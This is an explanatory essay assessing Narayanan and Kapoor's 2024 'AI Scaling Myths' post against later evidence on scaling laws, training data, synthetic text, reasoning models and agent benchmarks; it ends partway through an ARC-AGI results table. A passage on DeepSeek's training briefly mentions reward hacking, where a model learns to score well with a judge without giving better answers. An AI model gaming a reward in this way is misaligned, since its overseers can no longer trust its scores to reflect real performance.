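# Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI Scaling Myths" (2024) and AI progress since

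## What the June 2024 post claimed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI Scaling Myths* on 27 June 2024 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, since renamed AI as Normal Technology. At the time of Princeton Engineering's interview about their book, also called *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan was a professor of computer science and director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor was a former Facebook engineer finishing a doctorate. The essay is about how far large language models can improve through size alone. Large language models are programs that learn to write by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word.

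Narayanan and Kapoor argued that model scaling would not by itself lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. Model scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), its training data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) together.

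### The view they opposed

The case for scaling began with its past success. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4×10^21, 3×10^23 and 2×10^25 operations. Each successor used roughly seventy times as much compute as the model before it and was visibly more capable. Many people expected such gains to continue as compute grew by many more factors of ten, perhaps as far as AGI.

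The post refers readers to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for an overview of both sides. Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer cites OpenAI's report that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models with up to 10,000 times less compute, and concludes that a trend spanning eight orders of magnitude should continue for the next eight. The Skeptic replies that nobody cares about next-token prediction for its own sake, and asks whether the curves correspond to progress towards generality. The post starts from a similar objection.

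A bolder forecast appeared when the post was nearly finished. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, describes *Situational Awareness* as a book-sized manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released on 4 June 2024. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner called it strikingly plausible that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". The abstract of his seminar that September, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), puts these trends at about half an order of magnitude a year from more compute and another half from better algorithms, with further gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own.

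Narayanan and Kapoor had drafted most of their post before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, and they did not try to rebut it point by point. They called it entertaining and thought-provoking but essentially trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by assuming that a past rate of improvement will continue. They also objected that Aschenbrenner treated benchmark scores as if they measured real-world usefulness.

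Neither Aschenbrenner nor Patel relied on model scaling alone. Aschenbrenner counted algorithms and unhobbling separately, and Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with advances in algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040. In the post's most emphatic sentence, Narayanan and Kapoor reject a claim about "scaling alone", which is narrower than what either Aschenbrenner or Patel had forecast.

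### What a scaling law predicts

The post begins with the so-called laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's next-token error from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

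L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is what a finite model adds to the loss, and B/D^b is what finite data adds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the law in this form. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

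Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those values, the size penalty is about 0.083 and the data penalty about 0.163, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Here it is about 6.9, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

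Training the same model on ten times the data, 14 trillion tokens, lowers the data penalty to about 0.086 and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the loss drops to about 1.86, a perplexity of about 6.4. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this improvement requires ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase in data would lower the loss by only another 0.04, and no amount of data could bring a model of this size below about 1.77. Ord finds the same steepness in OpenAI's 2020 measurements, where halving the loss took about a million times the compute. Ord considers the laws impressively smooth but reads them as showing poor returns, and adds that a model's practical value may grow much faster than these measures of its quality.

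The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The other, which the original team confirmed, was that the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

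The corrected constants leave the form of the law unchanged, but they shrink the benefit of ten times the data in the worked example by almost half. The loss now falls from 1.97 to 1.93, or from a perplexity of 7.2 to 6.9. The new constants also imply that the best use of a compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Chinchilla used. The old ones implied about 70.

The post's first point holds whichever set of constants is used. The formula predicts a model's average error over text from its size and the amount of training data, and it has no term for specific tasks such as arithmetic, translation or finding a bug. Someone who knows that perplexity will fall from 6.9 to 6.4 therefore still doesn't know which additional tasks the better model will be able to do.

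Chinchilla's results show the gap on a small scale. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same compute but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The published formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did predict text better on every part of the Pile, a large test collection. It also had higher average accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. But although Chinchilla improved on 51 subjects and tied on two, it did worse on four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios), and no one could have predicted which four from N, D and L.

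One can accept this point and still be optimistic about scaling. In *Scaling realities*, a November 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert defined a scaling law as a relation between test loss and training compute, and noted that the loss need not track performance. He also reported hearing nothing from inside the labs to suggest the laws were failing.

### From prediction error to AGI

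Narayanan and Kapoor called perplexity more or less irrelevant to the people who use a model. They wrote that what matters to users is emergent abilities, meaning skills that larger models show and smaller ones do not. They granted that every increase in scale so far had brought new abilities, but objected that no empirical regularity gives confidence that this will continue indefinitely. In a footnote, they allowed that emergence would become predictable if someone found a measure that rises smoothly even when the ability seems to appear suddenly, but they thought such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

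The post argued that new abilities might stop appearing if language models can only learn tasks that occur in their training data and cannot extrapolate beyond them. Narayanan and Kapoor called the evidence incomplete and open to a wide range of reasonable interpretations, but they leaned towards this sceptical view because models tended to do poorly on benchmarks that test how efficiently they learn unfamiliar tasks. If the view is right, more data stops helping once it contains every task it ever will. A model that learned from far fewer words, as children do, would reach the same limit, because the limit depends on which tasks the data represents and not on how quickly the model learns them.

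Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that data was getting harder to obtain. Companies had already used all the readily available sources, they wrote, and the obvious reserves, such as transcripts of YouTube videos, would add less than people supposed. They rejected the question of when data would run out, because companies could always find more text. But it was getting more expensive, since copyright holders now wanted payment, and collecting more could provoke a backlash from regulators and the public.

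People usually proposed synthetic data, text that a model has written or rewritten, as the remedy for a shortage of training data. Narayanan and Kapoor did not think developers were using it, or could use it, to increase the total volume. The uses they knew of filled particular gaps, in mathematics, code or languages with little written material. They made an exception for self-play, in which Go programs had improved by training on games against themselves. They thought self-play might also work for code generation, but expected it to work in few other domains.

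Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that by mid-2024, capability was no longer the barrier to adoption. Many applications were already possible, but nobody was building them. Cost was one of the main reasons, especially for agents that call a model tens or hundreds of times to finish one task. They took falling prices as a sign that companies were responding with smaller models. A bigger model looked to them like a poor investment, even if it would have new abilities.

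Narayanan and Kapoor expected training compute to keep growing for the time being, despite downward pressure on model size, because a smaller model needs longer training to reach the same level. Under the scaling law with the re-estimated constants, a model half Chinchilla's size would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to match its loss. That is 2.6 times as many tokens as Chinchilla used, and would take about 30% more training compute. The developer recovers the extra training cost over time because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

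Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no one could tell from a graph how long scaling would continue. No exponential trend continues forever, but a trendline does not show when it is about to end, and some technologies, such as processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds, had levelled off abruptly. They saw the decision to stop scaling as a business decision, which made it hard to predict.

The post closes with the ladder of generality, a picture of progress from Narayanan and Kapoor's book. Each rung is a way of computing that makes it less work to get a machine to do a new task. In the book, the rungs are special-purpose hardware, programmable computers, stored-program computers, machine learning, deep learning, pretrained models (trained once on broad data, then adapted) and instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests). Narayanan and Kapoor placed the chatbots of 2024 on the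 instruction-tuned rung. According to the post, an unknown number of rungs remained before AGI, and researchers at each earlier rung had been terrible at predicting how far it would take them or what would come next.

Narayanan and Kapoor also mentioned that company CEOs had been lowering expectations about AGI, but claimed only that this was consistent with the possibility that scaling would bring little further improvement.

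### How strongly the post made each claim

The post's headings are more confident than its text. For example, the passage under "Trend extrapolation is baseless speculation" concludes that nobody can tell when scaling will end. Based on the text rather than the headings, the main claims sort as follows.

| Strength | Claim | The post's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Scaling will not produce AGI by itself | "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" |
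| Categorical | New abilities follow no known law | "not governed by any law-like behavior" |
| Directional | Models do badly on tasks outside their data | "we lean toward the skeptical view" |
| Directional | Mass-produced synthetic text will not match more good human text | "unlikely" |
| Directional | The market favours smaller models | "strong downward pressure on model size" |
| Agnostic | How much scaling remains | "a couple of orders of magnitude" left, or none |
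| Agnostic | Which abilities the next tenfold increase brings | "anyone's guess" |

Narayanan and Kapoor never spell out how the claims in the lower rows support the one in the top row. Their points about data, cost and sudden plateaus are reasons companies might stop scaling, but they don't bear on what a much larger model could do if somebody built it anyway. On that question, the post offers only its doubt about extrapolation, the lack of any law of emergence, and the ladder. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first as a leaning, and the second is a statement about what nobody knows. "Virtually no chance" therefore depends heavily on the argument that if several rungs still separate instruction-tuned models from AGI, making those models bigger won't move them up the ladder.

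Because the claim is about scaling "alone", AGI from a much larger model of the 2024 kind, with nothing else changed, would refute it. AGI from scaling combined with a new training method would not, because in Narayanan and Kapoor's account the new method could itself be the next rung.

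## Training data, synthetic data and model size

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about continued scaling was about whether companies could get more training text, whether models could generate it, and whether anyone would pay to run a bigger model.

### How much text is left

Narayanan and Kapoor gave YouTube as an example of an overrated source of training data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, and some people supposed that transcribing YouTube would add ten or a hundred times the data companies already had. The site holds about 150 billion minutes of video. Even if all of it were non-stop speech at about 150 words a minute, it would yield 22.5 trillion words, or 30 trillion tokens, which is only twice Llama 3's training set. Narayanan and Kapoor put the real figure at "much less than" 15 trillion tokens, which would be right only if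 speech fills well under half of the minutes.

Educating Silicon (2024), a blog that had tried to add up all the world's text a month earlier, provides figures for checking this. It cites an academic project that counted 14.7 billion public videos with a mean length of 615 seconds, which gives the same 150 billion minutes. The project found speech in the first minute of 54% of videos and a person talking to the camera in 18%. At the blog's slightly slower rate of 140 words a minute, 54% of the footage would yield about 15 trillion tokens and 18% about 5 trillion; the blog used 25%, which gives 7 trillion.

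"Much less" is therefore fair if we count only videos that are mainly talk, and doubtful otherwise. The percentages are also shares of videos, not of minutes. The median video lasts 60 seconds, so a few very long ones hold most of the footage, and the share of footage that contains speech could be some way above or below 25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor then reduced the figure by at least another factor of ten to account for duplicates and poor quality, without giving evidence. For comparison, Educating Silicon estimates that removing every duplicate from FineWeb, a filtered 15-trillion-token collection of English web pages, would shrink it by a factor of about four.

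The discussion above concerns only video transcripts. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor acknowledged that training on the videos themselves might unlock new capabilities, and said they did not know whether anyone had tried it.

The best-known estimate of the total stock of text came out three weeks before the post. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text were usable for training, and that on current trends models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Their organisation, the research group Epoch AI, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for low-quality text and for training on the same text more than once. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue still uses the 300 trillion figure to argue that public data will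 soon run short.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much training data they use, but many makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do. Tramel keeps a tracker of these figures, taken from technical reports and last updated in February 2026. Many recent entries are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. The table lists these "active" parameters separately.

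| Model | Year | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Synthetic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | none |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 14 billion (all) | 10 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 109 billion (17 billion) | 40 trillion | not listed |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | not listed |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | not listed |
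| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 30 billion (3.5 billion) | 25 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | over 8 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | not listed |

A later report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes a family of open models from November 2026. Most of them were trained on 22 trillion tokens and the largest model on about 15 trillion, which is within the same range.

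These totals are far below the old trend. Epoch AI estimated that language datasets were growing 3.7 times a year. If that rate had held after Llama 3's release, training sets would have passed 400 trillion tokens by late 2026, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the text available. The largest disclosed set is a tenth of that projected size. Among open-weight models, then, data growth slowed sharply, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But their statement that companies were already using all the readily available sources looks too strong, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than twice Llama 3's total within about a year. Some of the later totals also include synthetic text, which Narayanan and Kapoor had not expected to add volume.

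### Synthetic text in bulk

Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that developers were not using synthetic data to increase the volume of training data, and could not do so. They also made the weaker claim that "mindless generation" of synthetic data would probably not work as well as having more good human text.

The most common way to make synthetic text in bulk is to rephrase existing text, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Nano. Nvidia selected pages of medium-high quality from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, rephrase them using five different prompts. (Such prompts typically ask for a cleaner version, a summary, or questions with answers.) This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, according to Tramel. Nvidia then trained Nemotron 3 Nano to predict the next token in both the rephrased text and ordinary web pages.

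Rewriting a page adds few facts, but it can still help training because a model tends to learn a fact better from several wordings than from one page repeated word for word. Rewriting can also recover useful material from badly written pages.

The other method is generation, where the model supplies most of the content itself. A developer might ask for a maths problem with a full solution, or for a conversation about a given topic. An extreme example is Baguettotron, a small model of 321 million parameters from the French company Pleias. It trained on 200 billion tokens, all from a synthetic dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, or about four million training tokens per article.

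When the post appeared, the bolder claim was defensible. A month later, Meta reported that it had used no text from other language models in pretraining Llama 3.1 (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). But in December 2024 Microsoft released Phi-4, whose training mix was 40% synthetic text and another 15% rewritten web pages. These are shares of the tokens seen in training, so a document used five times counts five times. Nearly half of Trinity Large's training set was synthetic, and *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe. Developers are using synthetic data for volume, so the claim that they could not was wrong.

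The weaker claim has held up better. According to *K2-Horizon*, synthetic data at this scale easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns, so variety was the main constraint on the design. Maths problems and chat-style text helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while ordinary web text helped more as models got larger. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model trained on 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, likewise found that synthetic code usefully complemented real code, particularly for smaller models. If this pattern holds generally, synthetic text is least able to replace human text in the largest models, which need the most data.

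The large shares of synthetic text in training data show only that developers thought it was worth including, so they don't refute the weaker claim. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with extra human text and the other with the same amount of extra synthetic text, and repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

"Mindless" is ambiguous here, though, because the *K2-Horizon* team took great care over the variety of its synthetic data but rather little over its correctness. The team did not check most of its synthetic maths against reference answers or run the generated code. It removed only obvious defects, such as cut-off text and endless loops, because stricter checks would have thrown away tokens and reduced variety.

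The same report states that synthetic data was meant to "expand the model's support beyond natural data", which means covering kinds of text that people rarely write down. Nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked problem-solving with explicit reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested a ceiling set by the tasks found in the data, but that ceiling is less firm if developers can add tasks on purpose.

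### Smaller models, trained for longer

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about model size was about cost. Using a finished model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, against 6 in training, because it only has to make predictions and doesn't have to adjust its parameters afterwards. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens for its users, the total is

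6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

The second term exceeds the first when T is more than three times D. This happens quickly for a popular model, and every later token takes less compute if N is small.

The half-size Chinchilla from the discussion of scaling laws needs about 30% more training compute to match the original, or about 1.8×10^23 extra operations. It then saves 70 billion operations (2 × 35 billion) on each token in use, so its total compute falls below the original's after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

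"AI Scaling Myths" gives the example of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model and puts its training compute at 20 times that of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. Training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. This gives 7.2×10^23 operations for the newer model, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 4.2×10^22 for the older one, which trained on 1 trillion. The ratio is about 17, so the post's figure is slightly high, but its point holds. Developers have since trained small models on far more data per parameter. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters and trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the larger ones, which is 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

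For closed models, Narayanan and Kapoor had to infer size from price. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least about as good, so they guessed that it was smaller. They called price a rough proxy. It is a weak one because it also reflects profit margins, competition and how efficiently the chips run. Computation per token also depends on active parameters rather than total parameters. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses about a thirteenth as many for each token.

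A LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), shows that prices give only a rough idea of model size. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had used prices and likely profit margins to estimate that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters. Although the prices had not changed, Nesov cut the estimate to 450 billion after new information about the models' training compute, partly by assuming that the chips ran less efficiently.

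The claim in "AI Scaling Myths" that there was "strong downward pressure on model size" turned out half right for open models. Total parameters rose from 405 billion in Llama 3.1 to a trillion in Kimi K2, while active parameters fell by a factor of ten or more. The post anticipated this in a footnote about mixture-of-experts designs. Its forecast that training compute would keep rising was less accurate. Multiplying 6 by active parameters and tokens gives about 3.8×10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, 3×10^24 for Kimi K2 and 7×10^24 for GLM-5, so the two later flagships each took less than a fifth of Llama's compute.

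Training compute did grow for the leading closed models. Epoch AI finds that it has risen about fivefold a year for frontier models since 2020. The largest known training run on its list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations, 25 times Ord's figure for GPT-4.

### GPT-4.5 and the pause in pretraining gains

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the clearest public test of what a larger model could do without training in long reasoning. For more than a year there was little public data on how much its size had helped. Then Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss L in the scaling law, here measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Anthropic then set these values beside scores on AECI, its internal version of an index that combines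 many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives both sets of numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, with a perplexity of 2.40 against 2.47, and scored ten points higher, so scaling still worked. But o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, gained about 15 and 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no improvement in loss. These results gave companies more reason to spend money on reasoning than on larger models.

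Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains the pause that followed in much the same way. Researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Chips were also scarce. A run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI was thought to have for all its work. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that a business decision would end scaling, and for a while that more or less happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

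Pretraining loss then began to fall quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's numbers. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reached a loss of 0.761. The test set is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, so these estimates call for some caution. Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

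Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a trendline gives no sign that it is about to flatten. OpenAI's curve suggests that the same is true of a flat line that is about to drop. Someone who saw the data at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was finished.

OpenAI's chart plots the drop only against dates, so it doesn't establish whether bigger models caused it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the numbers as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains, but wanted to see the same chart plotted against training compute.

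### Kaplan's figures for Claude

Anthropic supplied part of the missing information twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, many of them considerably fewer. Some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same amount of compute, had dominated the growth in capabilities.

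A limit of 10^26 is only five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 was a seventyfold increase. Most of these models were not built by repeating that increase, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right to doubt that progress would come from doing so.

The figures also support one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price. According to 机器之心, Sonnet also had a lower pretraining loss (0.279 against 0.295), so the cheaper and presumably smaller model was better even at predicting text.

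Other parts of the post have held up less well. By late 2026 the loss of Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, had fallen to 0.237, so pretraining kept improving despite any trouble companies had finding text. Companies also kept releasing large models. Anthropic's newest models range from the small Haiku 5.5 to the much larger Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes one model for the hardest projects and a more efficient one for everyday work. Companies now seem to find enough customers for both, so a bigger model is not always the poor investment Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was.

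Kaplan's "most" also allows for exceptions. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. If they did, some of Anthropic's strongest models may owe more to scale than that figure suggests.

The effects of better algorithms are also hard to separate from those of more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, mixture-of-experts designs make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that never trained at the larger scale would hardly benefit from them.

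Finding better methods also takes compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. On that assumption, doubling research compute with the same researchers speeds up progress by about 37%. A Claude model that took less than 10^26 operations to train may therefore depend on many additional operations that Anthropic used to work out how to train it.

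## Reasoning models and the authors' December 2024 forecast

OpenAI's o1 and o3 improved far more than their pretraining loss would suggest because OpenAI added another stage of training. This stage turns a language model into a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Reasoning models are one form of inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers, through longer reasoning or many attempts. OpenAI published little about its method, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's method in detail.

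### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

DeepSeek started with a model that had only been pretrained and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, showing its reasoning. A program then compared each answer with the known solution or ran the code against tests. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model's parameters to make successful reasoning more likely and unsuccessful reasoning less likely. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a required layout but did not grade the reasoning.

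The size of each adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving out the reward for layout). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to +3.87, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, though practice on easier questions may help it get some answers right later.

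DeepSeek's model produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of long reasoning to copy.

This resembles the self-play of Go programs, with the answer checker in place of the game's rules. The main difference is that people still supplied the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected domains with large gains from self-play to be "the exception rather than the rule", with code perhaps among the exceptions.

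DeepSeek's experience with tasks whose answers are harder to check partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. For general requests, it used another model as the judge, trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It used this judge only in the last 400 of 1,700 training rounds, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores from the judge without giving better answers. But mathematics and programming are large exceptions, and the post gave little indication of how far progress in them would go.

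### The December 2024 essay

Narayanan and colleagues wrote "Is AI progress slowing down?" after three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. Many people in the industry concluded that model scaling was over and that inference scaling would replace it. The essay called this premature because many ideas for continuing model scaling had not yet been tried. That caution was vindicated when OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling again in 2026.

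The essay forecast rapid short-term gains from inference scaling because so many easy improvements remained. It said the gains would be uneven, hard to predict, and mainly on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Reasoning can't produce a good translation if the model hasn't learned the language's idioms. Early results for o1 fitted this forecast, with large gains on mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, smaller ones on biology, and almost none on English.

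Narayanan and colleagues were less sure about the long run. They recalled that reinforcement learning had mastered Atari games a decade earlier but had not spread much beyond games, and they saw similar limits for reasoning models. They also doubted that generating millions of tokens would help with any real problem.

### How an imperfect checker limits retrying

Part of that doubt came from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), a paper by the same three people that was first called "Inference Scaling fLaws". It studied the simplest kind of inference scaling, in which a model generates answers until a checker accepts one.

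Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will be accepted, but they don't change that percentage. If the model were right half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers would be right.

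To see how much this matters, Stroebl and colleagues used a set of programming problems whose original tests miss many bugs. They used those tests to accept or reject models' answers, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted answers worked. Weaker models got more wrong answers past the original tests. Some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

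The team then gave each right answer a point and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the check. The best number of attempts was often below ten even when computation was free, and sometimes zero. The model solves easy problems early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues excluded the training behind o1 from their definition of inference scaling, so the success of reasoning models doesn't contradict them. Unlike retrying, training can raise the 1% in the example. The researchers also singled out formal proof checkers, which never accept a wrong answer. With such a checker, the model in the example could usefully keep trying for as long as the budget allowed.

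### Agents on CORE-Bench

The December 2024 essay reported that reasoning models had so far done little to improve agents. Its evidence was *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test from the authors' own group with 270 tasks drawn from 90 scientific papers. In each task, an agent must rerun a paper's code and answer questions about the results. The best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, but 24% with the reasoning model o1-mini.

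Narayanan and colleagues suggested two causes and thought both could be fixed. Scaffolds, the programs that turn a model into an agent, used prompts written for ordinary models. Companies also had not yet trained reasoning models with feedback from tools, such as the error message after a failed command.

Progress was slow at first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24.4% for o3 and 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1 on the group's own scaffold. By June 2026, however, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent that scored 100% and several that scored 97.4% (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). They had first repaired the hardest version of the test after finding errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, so the older scores aren't strictly comparable. The agents also did well on 19 further tasks, most from fields the original test had left out, such as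 physics and engineering.

The first suggested cause now has strong support. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the group's scaffold and 94.9% with OpenAI's. The second is harder to test from outside because companies publish little about how they train agents. But the run that reached 100% used Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off, so long deliberation before each step can't explain the score, though training with tools might.

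### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that models can go beyond their training data, because models had done poorly on tests with unfamiliar tasks. The best-known such test is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

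Scaling up models did little to raise scores on this test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score from any method stayed around 34%. Then, in late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at about $20,000. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without reasoning still did poorly on the original test in March 2026. These results directly support the post's claim that size alone was not enough.

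Reasoning models later solved the harder versions too. ARC-AGI-2 uses grids with several interacting rules, and every puzzle was solved by at least two untrained people. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
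|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
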